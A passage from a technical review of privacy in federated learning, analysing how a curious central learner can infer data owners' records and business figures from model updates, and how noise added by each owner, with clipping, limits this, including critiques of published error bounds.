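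Requiring at least two owners in every round would not help. So and colleagues give an example with three rounds, each with a different pair. If A's and B's updates total 42, B's and C's total 19, and A's and C's total 37, then A's update is (42 + 37 − 19)/2 = 30, and subtraction gives the other two. Choosing participants at random does not help either. So and colleagues prove that, if updates stay the same and each round leaves out a substantial share of the owners, the learner can very probably recover every update after about as many rounds as there are owners.

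The proposed remedy is to restrict which groups may take part, so that the learner can never isolate the sum of contributions from fewer than a chosen number of owners. A simple way to do this is to keep the owners in fixed groups that always take part together, but this reduces the number of participants per round and slows training. With only three banks, the same banks would have to take part in every round and every run, and a round would have to be cancelled if one of them dropped out. The missing requirement is a participation rule that covers all the runs together.

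If each owner adds its own noise and replies separately, the learner gains nothing by subtracting, because it already has C's noisy reply. But A and B have answered in two runs, so they have drawn on their privacy budgets twice.

### Supervision, pricing and rivals

The honest-but-curious assumption puts no limit on how the learner uses what it sees. Without breaking this assumption, a central bank that runs the training and also supervises the banks could go back to the stored updates, notice that one bank seems to have more fraud than it reported, and order an inspection. An electricity market operator could likewise use retailers' updates to estimate their costs and then set its charges accordingly.

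Differential privacy for single records would not necessarily prevent this. It limits what the learner can find out about one payment, but a bank's overall fraud rate depends on thousands of payments. The missing clause would list the permitted uses. A supervisor with a legal duty to act on what it knows may find such a clause hard to comply with, so it may be safer not to let it read the updates.

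The assumption also allows the learner to be a competitor of the owners. A competitor has more reason to inspect what it receives, and if it is also one of the owners, it knows its own update. Suppose A runs the training in the subtraction example. A can subtract its own update of 30 from the total of 42 to get B's 12, then subtract 42 from the total of 49 to get C's 7. An outside learner with the same two totals could work out only C's update.

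Fung and colleagues argue that the usual coordinator has little incentive to protect privacy, because its goal is to learn as much as possible from the data. They assume their broker is neutral and separate from the data owners. Yet in their hospital example, one of the participating hospitals sets up the broker, which reintroduces a conflict of interest. The agreement should state any other roles the learner has. If the learner also owns data, the security analysis should treat it as a coalition of the learner and one owner.

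### Stored messages in other hands

The assumption describes how the learner behaves during training. Five years later, the learner may have new managers or an intruder may have copied its files, and none of these people have promised the banks anything. *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017) gives protection against future break-ins as one reason for assuming semi-honest parties. That reason makes sense if the protocol limits what the learner's view reveals, because someone who later steals the view can learn no more from it than the learner could.

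The protection may fail if the intruder can combine what the learner holds with information from elsewhere. In Saengtong and colleagues' scheme, for example, the learner holds the encrypted updates and the owners share a decryption key. An intruder who breaks into the learner this year and one bank next year gets both the updates and the key, even if the learner and the bank never colluded. The UN handbook accordingly distinguishes attackers who choose their targets in advance from attackers who move from one participant to another during the computation.

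What such an attacker finds depends on what the parties have kept. Canetti and colleagues credit earlier researchers with showing that existing cryptographic tools can protect against attackers who choose their targets along the way, as long as the parties actually erase old data when told to. Their main result is that security is still possible if the parties keep everything, but it requires a special kind of encryption.

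A learner may keep the messages unless the protocol tells it to delete them. To prevent this, the protocol would need to set a deletion date that also covers backups and keys. However, the owners cannot easily check deletion. Canetti and colleagues point out that operating systems often leave old data in memory or take snapshots of it, and that a separate device could copy everything the protocol uses. Jayaram and colleagues also question whether cloud services delete data when they claim to. Fung and colleagues' broker shuts down after training, which leaves less time for a break-in but does not prove that no copy remains.

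### Why trusting the computation is not enough

It is tempting to argue that the owners trust the learner to compute correctly, so they need only worry about what it sees. Written out, the argument has two premises:

1. The learner follows the protocol.
2. The protocol settles everything the learner does that could affect the owners.

If both premises are true, the only risk comes from the information the learner receives. But the second premise fails when the specification leaves choices to the learner. The learner that started with b = −2 and the one that reran training without C both followed the protocol, yet what each saw depended on what it chose to do.

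One way to repair the argument is to require a guarantee that holds for every choice the protocol leaves open. Farokhi and colleagues' algorithm does this for participation. The learner contacts one owner at a time, and each owner adds enough noise to cover replies in all T rounds, so it stays within its privacy budget however often the learner contacts it. But with ten owners, each expects to answer in only a tenth of the rounds, so it adds about ten times as much noise as that number of replies would need.

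The repair does not limit how the learner later uses what the guarantee allows it to find out. For example, the learner can still use a bank's overall fraud rate for supervision or pricing.

### What a usable trust statement should contain

The projects that Kuo and colleagues studied all rested on legal contracts, which are an obvious place for the missing clauses. For the three banks, the contract and the protocol together should cover at least the following:

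- **Model:** The banks approve the design, the loss function and the step sizes. Training starts from published values or from a random seed that the banks supply.
- **Conduct of each round:** The learner sends every bank the same model and weights the replies by agreed record counts.
- **Participation:** The contract names the banks and states which groups may train together, across all runs, and what happens if one drops out.
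- **Budget:** One total covers every query about a record, including test runs, failed runs and later retraining.
- **Outputs:** The contract states who receives the finished model, the intermediate models and the totals from each round.
- **Use:** The learner uses the updates only to train this model, unless the banks agree to something else.
- **Storage:** The learner deletes the updates, backups and keys by a fixed date, and any successor takes on the same duties.
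- **Roles:** The learner declares whether it owns data, competes with the banks or regulates them, and the security analysis states which parties may collude.

A bank can enforce the budget itself by refusing further queries, and it can check the starting parameters when they arrive. But it largely has to trust the learner about use and storage.

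## What the learner can infer from the updates it receives

The €840 payment leaked because the starting parameters left every other record out of the bank's average. If an owner computes its update from a single record, the learner can read that record whatever the parameters are.

### From one record to thirty thousand

Logistic regression is a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes such as fraud. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and turns the sum into a probability p. For a list of features x and a true label y of 0 or 1, the gradient of the usual loss is (p − y)·x for the weights and p − y for the bias.

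Take a record with features (3, 0.5) and label 1, for which the model predicts 0.8. The error p − y is −0.2, so the owner sends a gradient of (−0.6, −0.1) for the weights and −0.2 for the bias. The learner divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and gets (3, 0.5), the record's features. It also learns the label, because p lies between 0 and 1 and the error can be negative only if y is 1. Sending changed parameters instead of a gradient does not protect the record. *Fidel* (Enthoven and Al-Ars, 2021) shows that the step size multiplies both parts of the update and cancels in the division.

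Suppose the owner averages over two records, and the second has features (1, 2), label 0 and a prediction of 0.4. Its gradient is (0.4, 0.8) for the weights and 0.4 for the bias, so the averages are (−0.1, 0.35) and 0.1. Dividing the weight average by the bias average gives (−1, 3.5), a mixture of the two records with a weight of −1 on the first and 2 on the second. *No More Guessing* gives the general rule that the division returns a sum of the records, each weighted by its share of the total error.

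The owner has sent three numbers, too few to determine two records containing four feature values and two labels in total. A bank with 30,000 payments and 20 features holds 600,000 feature values but returns only 21 numbers per round, or 2,100 over 100 rounds. The learner cannot recover the whole table from those replies.

The learner may still recover parts of the bank's data, even from a gradient averaged over 30,000 records. Suppose one feature is 1 for payments to a certain merchant and 0 for all others, so that only payments to that merchant affect the gradient for that feature's weight. If the learner knows from elsewhere that the bank has just one such payment, it can tell from a gradient of −0.8/30,000 that the payment was fraudulent and that the model had given it a 20 per cent chance of fraud.

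### Testing whether a record was used

Recovering records is called reconstruction, or gradient inversion when the learner works from gradients. In membership inference, the learner already has a record and tries to determine whether the owner trained on it. In property inference, it tries to infer something about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of payments that are fraudulent. Boenisch and colleagues note that earlier work had found all three kinds of leak in model updates.

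The merchant feature allows a simple membership test. If its gradient is exactly zero, the bank almost certainly has no payments to that merchant, so a candidate payment to it is almost certainly not in the data. A nonzero gradient means the bank has at least one. More generally, the learner can compute the gradient that a candidate record would produce and check whether the update points in that direction more than chance would explain. In later rounds, it can also check whether the model fits the candidate unusually well.

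Membership in the training data can itself be secret. If the banks train only on accounts they have reported for suspected money laundering, anyone who learns that an account is in the data also learns that it was reported. Membership is harder to test from an average over many records, since each of 30,000 records contributes only 1/30,000 of the total. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues point out that the test is easier when the owners' data differ a lot, because a record may then fit one owner's data much better than the others'. A learner such as a central bank, which may see some of the same payments through other channels, would have many candidate records to test.

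### Fitting a guess to the gradient

Reconstruction from neural networks usually works by trial and error. The learner starts with a randomly generated record, computes the gradient it would produce, and compares this with the gradient the owner sent. It then adjusts the record to bring the two gradients closer, and repeats the process thousands of times. The learner needs only the model and the update, both of which it already has, and it can run the whole reconstruction after training ends.

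Zhu and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 on small image networks, and Geiping and colleagues extended it to larger images and deeper networks a year later. Most of these early successes involved one image at a time.

Enthoven and Al-Ars used the division method instead. Each neuron in a network's first layer has its own weights and bias, so the learner gets a different mixture of the records from each one. Many neurons respond to only some records, and when a neuron responds to just one, the learner can recover that record intact. Enthoven and Al-Ars recovered an average of 20 images from a simple network trained on 30 small ones. Boenisch and colleagues found that the same effect weakens as batches, the groups of records behind each update, get larger.

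### A test on modern image models

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* examines whether an honest-but-curious learner could reconstruct an owner's images from its updates with the models people use today. The researchers made the task easy for the learner. In most tests, the owner computed its update from one image in a single step, the learner knew the label, and the researchers had picked images that were especially vulnerable. They also ran each attack repeatedly with many different settings.

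The learner can improve its reconstruction of the owner's images by using batch statistics. Many image models rescale their internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch, and the owner's update includes running averages of these statistics. By default, each updated average is 90 per cent the old average and 10 per cent the current batch's value. The learner sent out the old average, so it can calculate the batch's value exactly, as ten times the updated average minus nine times the old one. It then looks only for images that fit these statistics.

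Even so, most of the attacks failed. The table shows the results for models in their normal training set-up, with a similarity score where the study gives one (1 means identical images).

| Model | Task | Images behind the update | What the learner recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Classifying photographs | 1 | Coarse shapes and colours (0.387) |
| Swin-T | Classifying photographs | 2 | Almost pure noise (0.108) |
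| ConvNeXt-T | Classifying photographs | 1 | Faint overall colour (0.343) |
| SwinV2-T | Classifying photographs | 1 | Faint overall colour (0.338) |
| MaxViT-T | Classifying photographs | 1 | Almost pure noise (0.214) |
| ViT-B/16 | Classifying photographs | 1 | Almost pure noise (0.017) |
| YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet, DETR | Detecting objects | 1 | Noise or weak colour |

The attack did work on one version of ResNet-18, an older network, even with batches of 16 small images. It also worked on Swin-T and SwinV2-T after the researchers adapted them to small images. It recovered faint outlines from YOLOv8-nano when the owner rescaled with fixed statistics instead of the current image's.

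To find out why attacks failed, the researchers moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image. At each step they compared a move towards the true image with ten random moves of the same size. For the object detectors in normal training, at least one random move matched the gradient better than the move towards the true image 88 to 97 per cent of the time, so the gradient doesn't guide a search that starts from noise. For small-image versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, the move towards the true image usually matched best, yet the attack still failed. The researchers suggest that many different images produce almost the same gradient.

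Although the study tested multiple models, its evidence is limited because each setting had only one target image. The researchers chose the image for the photograph classifiers by testing it on Swin-T. The similarity scores also don't reliably indicate success. A ResNet-18 reconstruction that the researchers counted as successful scored 0.054, far below the failed one from SwinV2-T. Their verdicts therefore depend partly on how the images looked to them. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software.

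The study also leaves out attackers who already know what the data tend to look like. It cites earlier work that used a second, pre-trained network to reconstruct full-size photographs from a model similar to ViT-B/16. The study warns that its conclusions may not hold for medical imaging, which often uses small networks and low-resolution images, or for data other than images.

### Records in tables

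Banks and electricity retailers mostly hold tabular data, as did the two Swedish healthcare providers whose case prompted the feasibility study. The providers were using federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The project went no further after the Swedish data protection authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract.

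The main evidence on tables comes from Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *TabLeak*, who attacked a small neural network from the position of an honest-but-curious learner. They ran the trial-and-error search many times from different random starts and combined the results. On census records, with the labels known, they recovered the following shares of the values:

| Records in the batch | Attack | Informed guessing |
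|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.9% |
| 32 | 79.3% | 58.0% |
| 128 | 71.4% | 61.2% |

The baseline for the attack is a guesser that ignores the update but knows how common each value is. The attack's advantage over this baseline shrinks from 41 percentage points to 10 as the batch grows from 8 records to 128.

However, averages can hide how much the learner can recover. Where the repeated searches agreed on a value, it was usually right, so the learner can tell which parts of a reconstruction to trust. At 128 records, the quarter of values with the most agreement was about 94 per cent correct. Some of these may be values that most people share, which are easy to guess anyway. Vero and colleagues estimate that such an attack on all US banks would expose 65 million people, but they count a quarter of the values as a quarter of the customers.

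Accuracy depends heavily on the type of model. With batches of 32, it rose to 89.6 per cent on a larger network but fell to 44.5 per cent on logistic regression, which is worse than guessing. This fits the earlier comparison of how many numbers are sent with how many values are hidden. One layer of the small network has 10,000 weights, while 32 census records with 14 features hold only 448 values. A logistic regression update contains far fewer numbers than the network's.

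The attack's accuracy also depends on training conditions. It fell from 79.1 per cent after one pass through the data to 64.5 per cent after fifteen, but a curious learner can attack the early updates. When owners trained on 32 records ten times before sending an update, the attack was still 72.8 per cent accurate, compared with 57.7 per cent for guessing.

In *DPxFin*, Kanagavelu, Nepal and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack on synthetic bank transactions labelled for money laundering. With 64 records per batch, the attack recovered 92.9 per cent of the values, and 58.5 per cent once the owners added noise. The paper does not report how well guessing would do, so the first figure is hard to interpret. Some columns, such as the year and the currency, may be easy to guess.

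*No More Guessing* argues that tables seem safer than they are because nobody can recognise a wrong reconstruction by eye, since a false income looks as plausible as a real one, whereas a badly reconstructed photograph is visibly garbled. Some passive methods recover records exactly, but only from batches with fewer records than features. Batches of images easily meet this condition because each image has thousands of pixels, but batches of tabular data rarely do. The paper's own attack avoids this restriction but requires a malicious learner.

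### How much comfort to take from failed attacks

Several reviews agree with the feasibility study that passive reconstruction poses little threat in practice. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) says it poses "limited threats" in practical systems. A University of Toronto group reports in *gradient leakage in federated learning* that, while trying to design a defence, it found existing attacks were much weaker in production-like conditions.

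In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider trial-and-error reconstruction the most practical kind of attack, because it needs neither extra data nor a dishonest learner, but find its results unsatisfactory. Large batches, repeated labels, well-trained models and several local training steps all make it harder. They also prove an upper limit on the attacker's error that grows with the square root of the batch size. A larger upper limit does not prove that the error itself grows, so the evidence that large batches make reconstruction harder comes from the experiments.

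Fan, Wang and colleagues take the opposing view in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* and present an attack meant for realistic settings. Newer attacks keep appearing, including one in *Cracking Federated Privacy* by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) that is designed to depend less on where the search starts. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists extensions to large batches, to text, and to information that builds up over many rounds. The last is especially relevant to banks, which send updates in every round.

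An attack can fail because the update does not contain the information, in which case no future method can extract it, or because the search is too weak, in which case a learner that has kept the updates can try again with a better one. For logistic regression on 30,000 payments, the first explanation is convincing for most records, but not for unusual ones such as the only payment to a merchant. For a neural network trained on small batches of table rows, the update contains more than enough numbers to encode the rows, and the attacks already work fairly well. A failed attack does not give the owner a guarantee in either case, because it shows only that one method did not work.

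### What an average reveals about the business

Averages over many payments protect individual records, but they reveal more accurate information about the bank's business. Suppose the banks train a logistic regression with all parameters starting at zero, as in Farokhi and colleagues' algorithm. Starting from zero made the €840 payment hard to pick out, but it also lets the learner calculate each bank's fraud rate exactly. The model at first gives every payment a probability of 0.5, so a bank's average gradient for the bias is 0.5 minus its fraud rate. If 300 of its 30,000 payments are fraudulent, the bank sends 0.49, and the learner knows after one round that the fraud rate is 1 per cent.

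The learner can infer the customer mix from the other gradients. Suppose 30 per cent of the bank's payments are online, and 0.8 per cent of all its payments are both online and fraudulent. The gradient for the "online" feature is half of 0.30, minus 0.008, which equals 0.142. The learner knows that 1 per cent of all payments are fraudulent, and online fraud cannot exceed that total, so the online share must lie between 28.4 and 30.4 per cent. The learner can do the same for foreign payments, age groups or any other yes-or-no feature. If the banks retrain every month, it gets these figures monthly for each bank.

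In later rounds, the learner can compare banks. Each bank's bias gradient is then its average predicted fraud rate minus its actual rate. A reply of −0.004 near the end of training means the bank has 0.4 percentage points more fraud than the shared model predicts for payments like its own. This excess might point to weak controls.

Decision trees can reveal even more detail. In boosted trees, which are popular for tabular data, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and each branch ends in a group of similar records called a leaf. *TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) shows how to work out the contents of each leaf from the statistics that owners share. In the first tree, if the starting prediction is 0.5, every record adds 0.25 to one of these statistics, so a total of 50 means 200 records. In a second statistic, each legitimate payment adds 0.5 and each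 fraudulent one subtracts 0.5, so a total of 70 means 170 legitimate payments and 30 fraudulent ones. If the leaf covers foreign payments above €500, the bank has disclosed how many of these it handles and that 15 per cent of them are fraudulent.

Di Gennaro and colleagues also used later trees to narrow down the individual records. With three owners and public data on strokes, they recovered between 73 and 87 per cent of the values, depending on the software. They counted a numerical value as correct if it was within about a third of a standard deviation of the true value. On a smaller diabetes dataset, the range was 54 to 73 per cent. Their attacker is another owner that follows the protocol and receives the trees because some systems send each owner's trees to all the others. A learner that passes the trees along could make the same calculations.

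## Privacy when each owner adds its own noise

An owner can protect single records from this kind of inference by adding noise to its replies, and Wu and colleagues prove how much noise is enough for a whole training run. Their proof relies on the learner's honesty at only one point, and the owner can remove that dependence by being the one to limit the size of each record's gradient. A dishonest learner can still spoil the quality of the model.

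### How much noise a reply needs

Suppose a bank replies with the average gradient of its n records. Let Ξ be the largest possible size of one record's gradient, where size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Changing one record replaces one gradient in the sum with another. Each has size at most Ξ, so the sum changes by at most 2Ξ and the average by at most 2Ξ/n.

The bank adds separate Laplace noise of scale b to every entry of the average. With the fraud counts of 300 and 299, a shift of 1 changed the density of any report by a factor of at most e when the noise scale was 1. In general, a shift of s changes it by a factor of at most e^(s/b). The factors for the separate entries multiply, so only the total shift matters, and the density of one reply changes by a factor of at most e^(2Ξ/(nb)). Over T replies the limit is e^(2ΞT/(nb)). Setting this equal to e^ε gives

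b = 2ΞT / (nε)

The learner updates the model between rounds, so each query depends on earlier replies and the replies are not independent. The limit on each new reply still applies, because given the same earlier replies, the learner would choose its next parameters in the same way whichever of the two datasets the bank held.

For 100 rounds, a bank with 30,000 records and a budget of 1 needs a noise scale of 200Ξ/30,000, or about 0.0067Ξ. An owner with 1,000 records and a budget of 0.1 needs a scale of 2Ξ, which is 300 times as large. The entries of that owner's true average gradient add up to at most Ξ, so adding noise of this scale to every entry obscures the gradient.

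Dividing the budget evenly among the rounds is wasteful when there are many. Much of the later literature uses a looser definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the original inequality. The noise then needs to grow only roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. With δ at one in a million and a total budget of 1, a composition theorem in Dwork and Roth's book lets each of 100 replies use a budget of about 0.018 instead of 0.01. With 10,000 replies, each can use about 0.0018 instead of 0.0001, so the noise is about 18 times smaller.

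### What the guarantee depends on

The proof has four premises:

1. No record's gradient is larger than Ξ at any parameters the learner sends.
2. The bank adds fresh noise of the right scale, and the learner cannot predict it.
3. The bank sends at most T replies.
4. Nobody who works only from the replies can weaken the guarantee.

The fourth is a mathematical fact about differential privacy. The bank can ensure the second and third by itself, but the first depends on what the learner sends.

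Wu and colleagues define Ξ at the parameters the learner actually sends. One of their two algorithms keeps these parameters within a fixed range, but the learner enforces that range. Suppose a loan model has one parameter θ and predicts an interest rate of θx, where both x and the true rate y lie between 0 and 1. With a squared loss, a record's gradient is 2(θx − y)x. If θ stays between −1 and 1, the gradient's magnitude is at most 4, so the bank sets its noise for a shift of up to 8/n in the average gradient over its n records. If the learner sends θ = 1,000, changing a single record can shift that average by about 2,000/n, and a reply that should have used a privacy budget of 0.01 uses 2.5.

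The other algorithm doesn't restrict the parameters to a range. Wu and colleagues argue that a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, keeps the model in a bounded region. But Laplace noise is occasionally large enough to push the model out of any bounded region. In *Private Non-Convex Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, Lowy, Ghafelebashi and Razaviyayn (2023) note that for linear regression and similar models, the limit on the gradient is infinite or impractically large unless the parameters stay within a restricted range.

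The bank can solve this by clipping, which means scaling down any record's gradient that exceeds Ξ in size before averaging. The first premise then holds whatever the learner sends, and the privacy proof does not depend on the learner's honesty. Even if the learner ignores one bank, sends each bank a different model or invents replies from a bank that does not exist, it finds out no more about any record than the privacy budget allows.

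Clipping distorts the average gradient. If three records have gradients of 9, −2 and −4, their average is 1. Clipped at 3, they become 3, −2 and −3, and the average is −0.67, which moves the model in the wrong direction. A higher limit avoids this but requires more noise.

The bank also has to measure the gradient's size by the sum of absolute values, because the privacy proof by Farokhi and colleagues uses that measure. Their definition of Ξ uses the gradient's ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squares) instead. For a model with ten parameters, the sum of absolute values can be up to √10, or about 3.2, times the length. An owner that followed their definition could therefore add too little noise and end up with a privacy budget of 3.2 instead of 1.

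The bank must also count its replies over all runs that use the same records. It needs a good source of randomness and must draw new noise for each round, because if it used the same noise twice, the learner could subtract one reply from the other and cancel the noise. The source must be secret and separate from any seed the banks share to set the starting parameters.

### Who should take part

An owner with few records must add more noise to its replies, but the learner also gives those replies less weight, and the two effects cancel exactly. An owner's noise in the combined gradient has scale 2ΞT/(nε), where n is now the total number of records and ε is that owner's budget. Owners with the same budget therefore contribute the same amount of noise, however many records they hold.

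Wu and colleagues turn this into a limit on the model's error. For a strongly convex loss with smoothly changing gradients, they state that at the best point of the run, the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

(8Ξ²ρ / (Ln²)) · (1/ε₁² + 1/ε₂² + … + 1/ε_N²)

plus a remainder that they say becomes as small as one likes with enough rounds. Here L measures how strongly the loss curves, ρ sets the step size and N is the number of owners. Doubling every budget, or doubling the total number of records, cuts the limit to a quarter.

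Take two banks with 30,000 records each and budgets of 1. The sum of the 1/ε² terms is 2. A third bank like them would raise the sum to 3 but the total number of records to 90,000, so the limit would fall by a third. Now suppose the third owner is the one with 1,000 records and a budget of 0.1. The sum rises from 2 to 102, while the total rises only from 60,000 to 61,000:

(102/2) · (60,000/61,000)² ≈ 49

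Adding the extra owner makes the limit about 49 times worse. To avoid worsening it, that owner would need about 368,000 records at a privacy budget of 0.1, or a budget of about 3.9 with only 1,000 records.

Wu and colleagues tested owners of this kind, with 1,000 records and privacy budgets of 0.1. When two of them joined a larger owner, the model stayed poor even if the larger owner had 100,000 records and a large budget. They advise leaving out owners with few records and small privacy budgets. This makes sense for limiting noise, but the error limit compares the model only with the best one for the pooled records. It doesn't account for the benefit of covering a small bank's customers, who may differ from those of other banks.

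They also suggest that the banks could work without a central learner. Each bank would train its own model by querying the others, and would add no noise to its own gradients because nobody else would see them or the finished model. The bank would have to keep that model to itself. With three banks, each would answer two learners instead of one, and if those two pooled the replies, a privacy budget of 1 for each learner would add up to 2.

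### Experiments with loans and hospitals

To test the error limit, Wu and colleagues used about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform. They assigned 250,000 loans to each of three hypothetical banks and trained a linear regression to predict interest rates from ten features. The paper's introduction gives 350,000 per bank, but that would total more loans than the dataset holds. Each run had 100 rounds. They measured how much the private model's loss exceeded the loss of a model trained without noise, as a fraction of the noiseless model's loss.

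Raising each privacy budget from 1 to 10 made this excess about 100 times smaller, consistent with an inverse-square rule. The excess also fell with the square of the number of records. The same pattern held for card fraud.

Farokhi and colleagues repeated the loan experiment over 1,000 rounds with their asynchronous method, in which the learner deals with one owner at a time, and fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, with 250,000 loans per bank and a privacy budget of 1, the private model's loss is about 1.1 per cent above the noiseless model's. If the curve holds for much smaller banks, the loss at 10,000 loans each would be about eight times as high.

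They then asked whether a bank with 10,000 loans does better by joining or by training alone without noise. Joining was better with more than five banks if the budgets were at least 10, or with more than 100 banks if they were at least 2.5. Neither case is attractive, because a budget of 10 gives only a weak privacy guarantee and 100 owners is the top of the range that Avent and colleagues give for projects between organisations. The paper's abstract claims that more than ten owners with budgets of at least 1 are enough, but its loan results do not support this.

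The results for hospitals were weaker still. Farokhi and colleagues used New York State data from 86 hospitals, each with at least 10,000 records, to predict how long patients would stay. At a privacy budget of 10, only eight hospitals gained from joining.

Even these figures overstate the benefit of collaboration, because the comparison scores both models on all the owners' pooled records. A hospital cares mainly about its own patients, and the model it trains alone fits its own records best by construction. Several of the eight hospitals that gained are specialised, including a children's hospital and a cancer hospital. Their own models probably scored badly on the pooled records because their patients are unusual.

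### Problems in the theory

The error limit relies on extremely small steps. In round k the learner takes a step of size ρ/(T²k). Over T rounds these steps add up to roughly ρ ln T/T², so the model moves less when the owners agree on more rounds. With ρ = 1, the total is about 0.0005 for T = 100 and 0.0000075 for T = 1,000.

Suppose the loss is θ²/2, so the best parameter is 0, and training starts at θ = 1. After 100 rounds without noise, θ is still 0.9995. Yet the theorem implies that the error can be made arbitrarily small with enough rounds and enough records.

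The mistake seems to be in how the proof uses the number of rounds, T. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the loss must eventually come down, but the proof assumes that this happens within T rounds. With these steps it would take something like e^(T²) rounds. Making ρ proportional to T² would restore steps of a normal size, but the error limit, which is multiplied by ρ, would then grow as T². Farokhi and colleagues' method has a similar problem. Its steps are constant but proportional to 1/T², so their sum over T rounds is proportional to 1/T.

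A second error is that the appendix of Wu and colleagues' paper uses the variance of the noise in a single entry of the gradient, when it should use the total variance over all the entries. The loan model has ten parameters, so the total is ten times larger. Farokhi and colleagues also use the single-entry variance.

The limit grows faster than this with the number of parameters, d. In *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021) observe, about a different paper, that a correct limit of this type must grow at least as fast as d². One factor of d comes from adding noise to d entries. The other arises because the limit contains the square of the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and that sum can be √d times the gradient's ordinary length.

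Lowy and Razaviyayn also object that Wu and colleagues' theorem requires the number of rounds to be "large enough" without saying how large, and that the constants in a second theorem may depend on that number. Both objections are fair, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge the second in a footnote. A third objection, that the remainder makes the limit trivial, seems to rest on a misreading. Wu and colleagues use two similar-looking epsilons, and Lowy and Razaviyayn appear to mistake the arbitrarily small remainder for the privacy budget.

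The experiments do not support the theorem, because they used the other algorithm, which takes larger steps and averages the models from different rounds. For that algorithm, Wu and colleagues prove only that the error falls at least in proportion to 1/ε, not 1/ε². The inverse-square pattern for loans has a simpler explanation, which applies to almost any method that adds noise to gradients. With a squared loss and fixed steps, the final parameters depend linearly on the noise, as long as they stay inside the permitted range. The average extra loss due to noise is then proportional to the noise variance, which is proportional to 1/(nε)².

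None of this affects the privacy guarantee, which does not depend on the step sizes. The variance of the noise in the combined gradient also still rises by a factor of exactly 49 when the small owner joins. Only experiments show how good the model will be for a given number of rounds, number of parameters and privacy budget. Wu and colleagues present their formula as a way to predict this before training, but they fitted the lines in their plots to results they already had. Banks that want a forecast would first have to calibrate the formula on similar public data.

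### Four levels of trust

Lowy and Razaviyayn give a general definition of the protection that owner-added noise provides, which they call inter-silo record-level differential privacy, where a silo is a data owner. It requires that all the messages an owner sends during training, taken together, satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any two datasets that differ in one record, whatever data the other owners have and whatever messages they send. The guarantee therefore holds even if the learner and all the other owners collude. Such collusion would defeat the shared-key encryption scheme of Saengtong and colleagues.

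Customers have to trust their own bank, which sees their payments anyway. Other definitions of privacy require less or more trust, and the amount of noise changes accordingly. The table gives the part of the error due to privacy, for convex losses and N owners with n records each. It leaves out constants and logarithms and assumes one record per customer.

| Level | Who adds the noise | Whom the customer trusts | Error due to privacy |
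|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Each customer | Nobody | √d / (ε√(nN)) |
| Inter-silo | Each bank | Own bank | √d / (εn√N) |
| Shuffled | Each bank, but less of it | Own bank and a shuffler | √d / (εnN) |
| Central | Usually the learner | Own bank, the learner and the other banks | √d / (εnN) |

A simple count shows where these rates come from. Suppose three banks want to know how many of their 90,000 customers were victims of fraud, with a privacy budget of 1. A trusted learner can sum the exact counts and add Laplace noise of scale 1 once, giving an error with a standard deviation of 1.4. If each bank adds its own noise, the total contains three independent noise terms, which partly cancel, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of √3, to 2.4. If each customer adds noise to their own yes-or-no answer, the total contains 90,000 noise terms and the standard deviation is 424.

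Replacing a trusted learner with noise at each owner generally makes the privacy error √N times larger. The error is only about 1.7 times larger with three banks, but ten times larger with 100 owners. Adding noise at the customer level would multiply the error by another √n, or about 173 for banks with 30,000 customers each. For strongly convex losses, the rates in the table are squared, so the gap between a trusted learner and noise at each owner becomes a factor of N.

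Lowy and Razaviyayn prove that no method in a broad class can do much better than the inter-silo rate. They compare this rate with the error from having a limited sample, which is about 1/√(nN). For three banks with 30,000 records each, a model with 30 parameters and a privacy budget of 1, the sampling error is about 0.0033 and the privacy error about 0.0001. They call this "privacy for free". But these figures leave out constants and logarithms that could change the comparison substantially. The theory is also far more favourable than Farokhi and colleagues' hospital results.

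Their own experiments are small. In one, they divided the medical costs of 1,338 people among several owners by amount. With privacy budgets of 2 or more, their method did about as well as Federated Averaging without noise. Federated Averaging is a weak benchmark for data divided this way, because each owner's local steps pull the model towards its own customers.

The original inter-silo rate applied only if all the owners' data came from the same distribution, which is unlikely for banks with different customers. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction. Its method works in phases, each using a fresh batch of records half the size of the previous one and keeping the model closer to the last result. Each record belongs to only one batch, so its privacy budget has to cover only one phase.

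The method also needs far fewer rounds. Gao and colleagues compare methods for a smooth loss and about as many parameters as each owner has records. In that case, the number of rounds falls from roughly nN to the fourth root of nN. For three banks with 30,000 records each, that means about 17 rounds instead of 90,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Neural networks do not have convex losses. The privacy proof still holds, because it needs only a limit on the size of each gradient, but the guarantees about the trained model are weaker. For general non-convex losses, Lowy and colleagues can guarantee only that training ends where the gradient is small, which might not be near the best model.

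A shuffler is a separate service that mixes up the owners' messages so the learner cannot tell who sent which. Each owner can then add less noise and, in theory, still reach the central rate without trusting the learner. (Secure aggregation is another way to narrow the gap.) Lowy and colleagues stress that anonymity alone provides no differential privacy, so the owners must still add some noise. For three banks, a shuffler can gain a factor of √3 at most, and the logarithmic factors in the theory could easily outweigh that. The learner might also recognise a bank by its replies.

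### When the learner adds the noise

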